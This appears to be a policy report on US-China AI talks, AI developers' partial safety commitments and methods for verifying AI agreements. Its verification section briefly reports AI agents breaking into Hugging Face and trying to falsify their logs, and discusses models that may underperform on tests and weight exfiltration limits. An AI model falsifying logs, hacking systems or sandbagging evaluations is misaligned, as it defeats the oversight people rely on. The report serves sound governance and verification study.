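Chinese officials kept saying "AI". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo discussed the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" two days after the statement. China most likely accepted the Americans' right to use their own word but did not adopt it. The White House's claim that the two sides agreed on a term is therefore weak, although the rest of its AI paragraph closely matches the Chinese text.

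### What neither government defined

The definition of an incident matters more than the name, but neither the Chinese nor the American text gives one. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in talks before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents amounting to national security threats. That would at least have set a threshold, but neither published text includes it.

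In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government had published the words "direct" or "serious" in September. The September wording covers any AI incident, but a government could use Bessent's version to justify not reporting an intrusion it considered minor.

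The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, who asked whether an incident could be a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and "who sits at each end" of the channel. A stolen model would be particularly difficult for the arrangement to handle, because the government receiving the alert might employ the thieves.

The same report quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on the problem the channel is meant to solve. If AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking deliberately. For the channel to help, a message needs to arrive quickly and the recipient has to know who has the authority to send it. The September texts set no deadline for an alert and do not require an answer.

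Below its eight outcomes, the Chinese text adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This second arrangement may overlap with the first. If an AI agent entered a military network, officials could not tell from the published texts which channel to use.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two governments' accounts differed more than in September. In the Chinese readout, reproduced in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi alone says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The statement doesn't mention military decisions or show whether Trump agreed. According to The Straits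 Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the same readout presented greater cooperation on AI as a joint pledge, along with an action plan for the whole relationship.

Bessent described an actual agreement in an interview with the broadcaster CNBC the next day. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, gives longer quotations from it, in which Bessent described the scope in three ways:

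- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions";
- no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a computer's choice of route for a supply truck. The second covers only major actions, but it seems to rule out autonomy during them. The third requires a human to be involved in starting an operation, but software might then run the rest. Bessent was speaking in an interview and may not have intended the versions to differ. But if the presidents agreed on one of them, nobody outside their delegations can know which.

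Trump gave a third account the same day at a White House press conference. He announced that he and Xi had agreed to implement "joint guardrails" but did not explain what they were. In September, according to ChinaTechNews, he had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After the Shenzhen summit, he told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Yet The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that on 19 November he had told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The remarks are compatible if Trump accepts rules that he and Xi make and rejects those made by international bodies, but he has not published a text that would confirm this.

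Both presidents probably said that humans should control AI, since both sides reported something similar. Of the three accounts, only Bessent's supports the claim that they agreed on a rule for military decisions.

### What happened after the summit

The White House published a detailed fact sheet within hours of the September visit. It was slower in November. Just after the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times noted that the US had not yet published its account. The following week, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the military agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. Frudd wrote that the White House had not answered a request for comment on the agreement before publication.

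The two governments did agree on a joint text about nuclear weapons that day. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) describes a declaration that China, Russia and the United States released in Shenzhen on 19 November. In it, the three leaders said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They could reuse a well-known sentence about nuclear war, but no familiar sentence exists for AI in military operations, so the negotiators would have had to choose among versions such as Bessent's.

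According to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), both sides had confirmed that the dialogue's next session would take place on 27 November, within the framework of their trade consultations. The article also reports that they agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, a looser deadline than the one in either government's text. As of 25 November, no other outlet or official announcement had confirmed the date, so it is less certain than the existence of the channel.

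Other follow-up talks had already begun. According to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026), the two countries' new Board of Trade held its first talks on agriculture in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry described the exchanges the day after as "candid, in-depth, and constructive". These are almost the same words as for the New York talks in September. Even a published readout may contain nothing about the content of the talks.

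### Unofficial work on shared terms

Unofficial talks could supply some of the missing definitions. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have held such talks on AI and security since 2019, and their experts have worked on a glossary of AI terms. A Chinese expert, summarised in the newsletter aisafetychina, considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and wants the official dialogue to take up narrower subjects, such as terminology and communication about incidents. She also warns that a government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

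Such a glossary is useful if it separates what both sides mean by a term from what only one of them means. The following entry for "super intelligence" illustrates this. It is based on the two governments' statements and does not come from the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary.

| Part of the entry | "Super intelligence" |
|---|---|
| Shared meaning | The technology that the dialogue and the incident channel cover |
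| American usage | Replaces "artificial intelligence" in US government documents |
| Chinese usage | Not adopted. China says "artificial intelligence" and respects the American wording |
| Risk of confusion | AI researchers often use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than humans |

The last row is a practical problem because "SI incidents" can be misread. In an essay published on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubted that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than humans in every field, VOA reported. A reader who took "SI" to mean that kind of system would conclude that the channel covers only systems nobody has built yet. The American government almost certainly means ordinary AI as well, but readers can't tell that from the sentence alone.

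The experts' work does not bind anyone, but it is useful because they can disagree about a word without either government losing face, and officials can later use the result. The experts can also record a difference that officials would rather leave vague. A glossary will not help if the governments understand each other's terms but want different things.

### How far each government wants the dialogue to go

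The two governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. In September, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on super intelligence, "but international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. He also rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control".

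On this view, governments may exchange warnings and testing methods, but no international body should gain authority over American developers. This is consistent with what the Americans accepted in September, since neither the dialogue nor the channel has any power over companies. It also suits the leading country, which would give up the most under common limits. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", and that this was unrelated to agreeing to keep a human involved in major military operations.

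China presents the dialogue as one part of a wider system. On 28 September, a journalist asked Guo whether talks with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Xinhua reported that he said the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was willing to continue exchanges with Washington alongside it. On 16 November, shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Mao responded to news that the United States and nine other countries had signed an AI declaration. She said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups, according to the financial news outlet Yicai (2026).

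China argues that AI affects countries that have no frontier developers, and that these countries should have a say in the rules. This position also serves China's interests. China can expect more sympathy in the United Nations than in a small group the United States has chosen, and wider rules would constrain the United States, as the leader in AI, more than China.

Both governments can take part in the bilateral dialogue because it does not yet require them to settle this dispute. But if their officials agreed on a definition of a serious AI incident, China could propose it to the United Nations as a model for all countries. Kratsios would very likely regard that as the drift he warned against. The Americans therefore have a reason to keep even a useful definition informal or unpublished.

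VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He still expected talks to help each government understand the risks and to build some confidence. If he is right, the dialogue could succeed without producing joint rules.

### Why they use separate readouts, and what it costs

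Separate readouts saved time in September. Trump had announced that all US documents would use "super intelligence", and China did not adopt the term. The negotiators would have had to agree on one name or print both in a joint statement. Instead, the two governments published separate texts within a day of each other, without resolving the difference.

Separate accounts also protect each leader from critics at home, who could have attacked the shared wording of a joint statement. Trump can tell Americans that he opposes international control of AI while agreeing to a channel with Beijing. Xi can appear in the Chinese account as the one who called for human control, without seeming to accept an American demand.

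China has signed joint texts on AI with other governments. In November, China and Australia announced in a joint statement that they had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad (2026) reported. These were easier partners, since neither competes with China for the lead in AI, but the two statements make it less likely that Beijing avoids joint AI texts on principle.

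The drawback is small for the existence of the incident channel, which both governments announced in nearly identical words, but large for the military agreement. If China deployed a weapon that chose its own targets, the United States could quote Bessent, and China could answer that it had never published any such commitment.

The agreement as Bessent described it leaves the United States more open to criticism than China. According to Frudd, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced on 30 September plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Critics could now ask whether each of its systems keeps a human involved, and could quote Bessent as the source of that standard. China has not confirmed the standard, much as the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile when it deployed the SS-19. Bessent may have left himself a way out with the word "major", which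 no one has defined.

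## How do AI developers record partial commitments, and do they keep them?

Governments can agree that humans should control AI, but companies train, test and release the most capable models, so many of the more detailed safety commitments come from AI developers. Like states, developers accept parts of texts. Some have signed a single chapter of a code. Others have written their own terms for a shared pledge, answered a common questionnaire, or made a promise conditional on what their rivals do.

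### Signing one chapter of the EU code

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they fulfil the duties. The code has three chapters (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

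| Chapter | Legal duties it covers | Providers concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documenting models (Article 53) | All |
| Copyright | Having a policy to comply with EU copyright law (Article 53) | All |
| Safety and security | Managing the risks of the most advanced models (Article 55) | The few that make such models |

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list.

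According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), signing the code changes how a company can prove that it complies with the AI Act, but not what the Act requires. If a company has signed, the Commission mainly checks whether it follows the code. A company that has not signed must prove compliance by other means, report its measures to the Commission's AI Office, and explain how they meet its legal duties, for instance by comparing them with the measures in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that opts out of one chapter loses the advantages of signing for that chapter only.

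Signing one chapter is quite different from making a reservation to a treaty. If other states accept a state's reservation, that state is no longer bound by the part it excluded. xAI, however, must still obey the law on transparency and copyright, and has given up only the easiest way of showing that it does.

The signature also doesn't show why xAI refused the other two chapters. xAI gave its reasons in a separate statement, quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other requirements harmful to innovation. Meta said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Google signed the whole code but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, much as a state joins a consensus and then gives an explanation of position.

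Readers can learn more from signing by chapter than from the AI summits' lists of signatories, because they can at least see which subject a company objects to. But a signatory may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office said it would not necessarily consider companies in breach of the code if they hadn't implemented everything immediately after signing. The Commission could not enforce the underlying duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since then it has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls.

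### A shared pledge with thresholds of each company's own

Sixteen developers accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the total later rose to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Among other things, a company's framework must cover

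- thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them;
- how the company will keep risks below those thresholds;
- what it will do if a model reaches one.

The companies promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". Suppose one company treats a model as intolerable if it helps a beginner make a known biological weapon, while another does so only if it helps an expert invent a new one. The first company could have to stop work on a model that the second would be free to continue, and both would have kept the pledge.

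Leaving the thresholds open made it easier for American, European, Chinese and Korean companies to accept the same text. But a reader who sees 20 names on it learns only that there should be 20 frameworks, and has to read each one to find out what that company promised.

Three other passages allow a company to do less without breaking its commitments. It can withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models, so it can comply by writing that they do not. It can also change its approach to any of the commitments, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. This appears to apply even to the promise not to develop a dangerous model.

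### A common questionnaire

In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, as part of their work on AI called the Hiroshima Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the reporting framework for this process. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report how they carry out the actions by answering a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

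Most of the questions require a description, such as how the company classifies risks or handles incidents. A few can be answered with "no", such as whether and how the company labels or watermarks AI-generated content so that users can recognise it. The following are invented examples of answers a company could give.

| Answer | What a reader can tell |
|---|---|
| "Yes. We attach a label in a common industry format to every image our models produce." | The company claims a specific practice, which outsiders can test |
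| "We take provenance seriously and are exploring several approaches." | The company probably has no labels yet, but it has not admitted this |
| "No. Our models produce only text." | The company thinks that the question hardly applies to it |
| "No. Labels are too easy to remove, so we spend the money on detection." | The company does not follow the practice, and why |

A company can record non-compliance, but only in its own words and only if it wants to. The form has no box for "not done", and the OECD neither grades nor verifies the answers, so the second answer would appear beside the first with nothing to mark the difference. Requiring companies to choose "done", "partly done", "not done" or "not applicable" before explaining their answer would fix most of this with little extra work, although some companies might then decline to answer.

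### A pause that depends on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for severe risks, shows how a commitment can become more conditional from one version to the next. In the first version (September 2023), Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for a model. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development. The second version (October 2024) allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

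Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe.

The new wording is more candid than an absolute promise that the company no longer intends to keep. It is also much weaker, because Anthropic itself judges how dangerous its model is and how far ahead the company is. If two companies of about equal strength adopted the same rule, neither would have promised to pause, even if both thought their next models were dangerous.

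OpenAI also made part of its framework conditional in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and would publicly acknowledge doing so. Outsiders can track this condition more easily than one based on a "significant lead", which is a matter of opinion, because a release is a public event.

### Who accepted Amodei's three steps?

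Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September 2026 for slower progress in AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies embed outside evaluators in their offices, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reports that the leaders of three rival developers posted their agreement within hours, but they did not all agree to the same thing.

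| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI (Sam Altman) | xAI (Elon Musk) | Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | Specific pledge, on its own | Specific pledge to do the same | General endorsement | General endorsement |
| Coordination among developers in democracies | Proposed it | General endorsement of pacing | General endorsement | General endorsement |
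| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Proposed it to governments | No specific pledge | No specific pledge | No specific pledge |

Musk's entire first reply was "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither his statement nor Altman's was a full endorsement of the plan. Only one of the three rivals had promised to do anything, which a headline about them agreeing could easily obscure.

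Amodei and Musk may also have meant different things by pacing. Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On Musk's reading, a company could pace the frontier while its unreleased models improved as fast as before. That would not address one of Amodei's two main worries, that companies already use AI to build the next generation of AI.

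Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination among developers are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The chief executives probably could not have made a specific pledge on coordination by themselves, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that they oppose it.

Anthropic carried out its own pledge quickly. On 15 October it announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the terms. Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR can publish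 its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

This last term matters most for the record because readers of a redacted report normally cannot tell whether a company removed a trade secret or something embarrassing. METR cannot reveal what Anthropic removed, but it can say on the record that it disagrees with a removal, so readers would also learn something if it raised no disagreement. Other evaluators have fewer rights, and those in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish.

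Anthropic did what it had promised, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs questioned how much the pledge achieves. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and pointed out that large banks, with which Anthropic had compared itself, get whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about the workload, and a clean report from six people would be little evidence about the parts of the company they had no time to examine.

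In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. Amodei described Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following this framework, which the company hoped "to formalize over time". He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and did not mention its lead over competitors. The February policy is still the more reliable record of what Anthropic has committed to, because it sets out the company's procedures, while this stronger-sounding statement is a sentence in an essay.

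### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which lists four layers of controls.

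| Layer | What each company is to do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Which results should stop a release |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's size and powers |
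| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls are "operating as intended" | Who counts as independent, and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | How soon |

The phrase "operating as intended" limits what an audit can find. If a company intends its controls to catch only the crudest misuse, and they do, an auditor could approve them without asking whether they are good enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits that had almost nothing in common.

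Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the assessment provision a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so it would gain from stricter rules on who may audit. Her question is still fair, because the accord as written lets a company choose and pay its own evaluator.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations, and that their companies are committed to the steps regardless. This wording could accommodate both Amodei, who wants legislation, and Trump, who does not, because "may" leaves the question open. The wording also commits the companies, not only the people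 who signed.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that several executives attended the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The list of signatures does not show whether the executives declined to sign the accord or were not asked to.

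Two months later, little of what has happened can be credited to the accord. METR's work at Anthropic fits the layer on external evaluators, but Anthropic had promised that access before the accord existed. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about early February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the force's task as coordinating federal policy, which differs from checking whether the six companies have kept their word. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so a published standard for audits would be the clearest sign of progress.

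### How companies did on the 2023 commitments

An earlier pledge to the White House is a better guide, because researchers have had time to check whether companies kept it. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the commitments. A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

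The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with four points (13%). Apple had joined about a year after the first companies, so it had less time to publish anything. Scores also varied a lot between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that made no such models got the points anyway. The average for the eight that did was 84% |
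| Public reporting on models | 64% | All 16 companies reported what their models could do |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the risks listed in the commitment |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The study reports two average scores for securing model weights, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The difference is almost certainly due to Palantir, which has zero points in one place and full marks in another. Three yes-or-no entries for a single company therefore move the average by six percentage points. Securing weights has the lowest average score of any commitment on either figure.

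Companies scored even lower on two individual indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company received the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Some companies had already published their own, more favourable accounts. Meta claimed to have kept the commitment to share information by publishing what its models could and could not do. Wang and colleagues did not count this, because they took the commitment to mean sharing something beyond what is already public. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not specify that these covered its AI systems. In both cases, the company and the researchers disagreed largely about what the commitment required, which the text left unclear. Wang and colleagues praised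 Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about it, although the page shows only Anthropic's own view.

### What a score from public documents can show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so the company may still have kept the commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their model weights. The low score for weight security could therefore reflect poor security, sensible secrecy or both. However, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests that the others could disclose more.

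A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a company did enough. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment didn't specify how much was enough. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 entries (76%), and the researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording.

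The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may have tried harder, but they are also large developers that would probably have tested their models and published reports without a promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they had changed because of it.

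### What happened to the Seoul promise

The promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is much easier to check, because it only requires seeing whether a framework exists. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found in November 2025 that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. The text required every signatory to publish a framework and made no exception for companies that were behind. Some of the eight might still argue that the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that they had none.

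In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, assessed the twelve frameworks that did exist against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

These percentages are not comparable with the 53% from the White House study, because SaferAI rated how good companies' promises were, while Wang and colleagues measured whether companies had kept them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the industries they used for comparison have had decades of practice. But they found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. The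 median company could triple its score by combining practices that other developers had already adopted.

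## Which AI commitments can other parties check?

A precise commitment can be as hard to check as a vague one if only the party that made it has the evidence. For each commitment, the other parties therefore need to know what evidence would show compliance, who could collect it, and which secrets collecting it would expose.

Two reports cover most of the known methods for verifying AI commitments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, combines six layers of verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates dozens of methods by feasibility and development time. Both assume that the inspected party may be a powerful state that wants to cheat.

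### Incident notification

A government can easily show that it sent a warning, because both sides keep a copy with the time of arrival, but it cannot easily show that it has reported every incident. The other side would discover a breach by learning of an unreported incident from another source, such as its own network logs, a victim, a whistleblower or the press. Failure to report an intrusion into a foreign network is therefore much easier to detect than failure to report a laboratory accident, which may leave no trace outside the building.

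Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider's or host government's failure to report a violation could indicate that it was complicit, since it should notice violations on its own chips or territory before a foreign inspector does. The same reasoning would work for incidents only if the parties had defined which incidents to report and how quickly. The American and Chinese texts of September 2026 define neither.

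Logs are weak evidence if the operator, or the AI system itself, can alter them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify their logs. Sharing complete logs would also expose secrets, such as an unannounced model, an unpatched security hole, or how a victim detected an attack.

For now, the two governments could at least check that their channel works by sending each other test messages without notice and timing the replies. These tests would show whether someone answers at night, but not whether that person would report a real accident.

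### Testing before release

The public can see when a company releases a model. To check a commitment to test models before release, an outsider also has to confirm that the company tested the model before that date, that the tested model is the one it released, and that the tests could have found the danger.

Whether the two models match is largely a technical question. An inspector can compare hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure that goes roughly as follows:

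1. The developer loads the model into a protected area of a chip, which runs only software that both sides have approved.
2. The evaluator runs the tests there. The evaluator does not see the weights, and the developer does not see the questions.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the weights and the code, and signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip.
4. After release, the chips that serve the public calculate the hash again, and an inspector compares the two.

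Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and even a harmless correction would produce a different hash. An agreement would have to specify which changes require a new test.

Scher and Thiergart rated this method moderately feasible, with one to four years of development, and doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined. Until the hardware improves, inspectors could watch the tests in person, much as METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, but they would see more of the developer's secrets.

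A hash cannot show whether the tests could have found the danger, which is a scientific question. Evaluators may lack the time or skill to bring out what a model can do, or the developer may have trained it to do badly on the tests. Scher and Thiergart write that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model is not performing below its ability. A commitment to test before release also does not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

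### Human control of military use

To check a commitment that a human will approve each attack, other parties would need to see the order to attack, a log of who approved it and how long they had to decide, and the weapon's software. The armed forces hold all of this and have strong reasons to keep it secret, since it would reveal their reaction times and targeting rules to an enemy. Outside observers can't tell whether an officer approved a missile launch or software launched it alone. An inspection would also soon be out of date, because a software update can take the decision away from the officer without visibly changing the weapon.

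Research offers little help with checking commitments on autonomous weapons. Baker and colleagues say inspectors might check limits on frontier models specialised for military purposes, for example by looking for weapons data in the training material. They add that small AI systems, which their methods largely miss, may often be enough for narrow military uses. Even a successful check would show only what a model had learned, not who decides to fire. Scher and Thiergart focus on general-purpose systems and leave autonomous weapons to other researchers.

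Outsiders can check whether a state has published a directive that requires human approval, and perhaps watch an exercise. Both are evidence of policy, but a state under attack may abandon its policy within minutes. Outsiders also have no published text of the military agreement that Bessent described in November, so they cannot compare a state's policy with it.

### Security of model weights

A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so a company may not know that they were stolen. The lack of a known theft is therefore weak evidence of good security. An inspector has to examine the defences: who has access to the weights, how much data can leave the building, and whether hired attackers managed to get in.

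Letting the other side inspect the defences would show it where they are weak. Instead, a third party that both sides trust could test them and report only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues do not claim to cover the general cybersecurity of AI companies, but they think whistleblowers could reveal whether most employees follow everyday security rules.

The amount of data leaving a data centre is easier to measure. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or 2,000 gigabytes. If network equipment limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to send out a full copy over the network. Inspectors could confirm this cap without reading any of the data. But it would not suit a data centre that serves the public. A billion answers a day at two kilobytes each also come to 2,000 gigabytes, so a cap high enough for this traffic would also let a thief send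 out the whole model in a day.

### Finding and counting the chips

Limits on training compute have the most developed methods. Baker and colleagues break the task into four claims that an inspector has to confirm:

- the operator really did the work it declared;
- that work complied with the rules;
- the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- there are no large data centres that the inspectors don't know about.

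A cheat needs to get past only the weakest of these checks, so strengthening the other three adds little.

Counting chips requires no new technology. Owners register their chips and the chips' locations. Inspectors visit, count the chips and compare the identifiers of a random sample with the register. Cameras and checks at the doors then show whether anyone moves chips in or out. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart rate registers and physical counts as highly feasible within a year if governments let foreign inspectors in. Inspections would mainly risk revealing the size and location of data centres, which are less sensitive than model weights. The United States and the Soviet Union shared similar information when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

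Checking a sample of chips from a register can show that declared chips are missing, but it cannot reveal chips that nobody declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers this the weakest point of all such schemes. Of about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

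Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, and work well for those that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. In one small test, image-recognition software found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Sites can be much smaller, since a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state deliberately hid it, although a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

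How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of that speed would reach different limits in the following times.

| Limit on one training run (FLOP) | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days |
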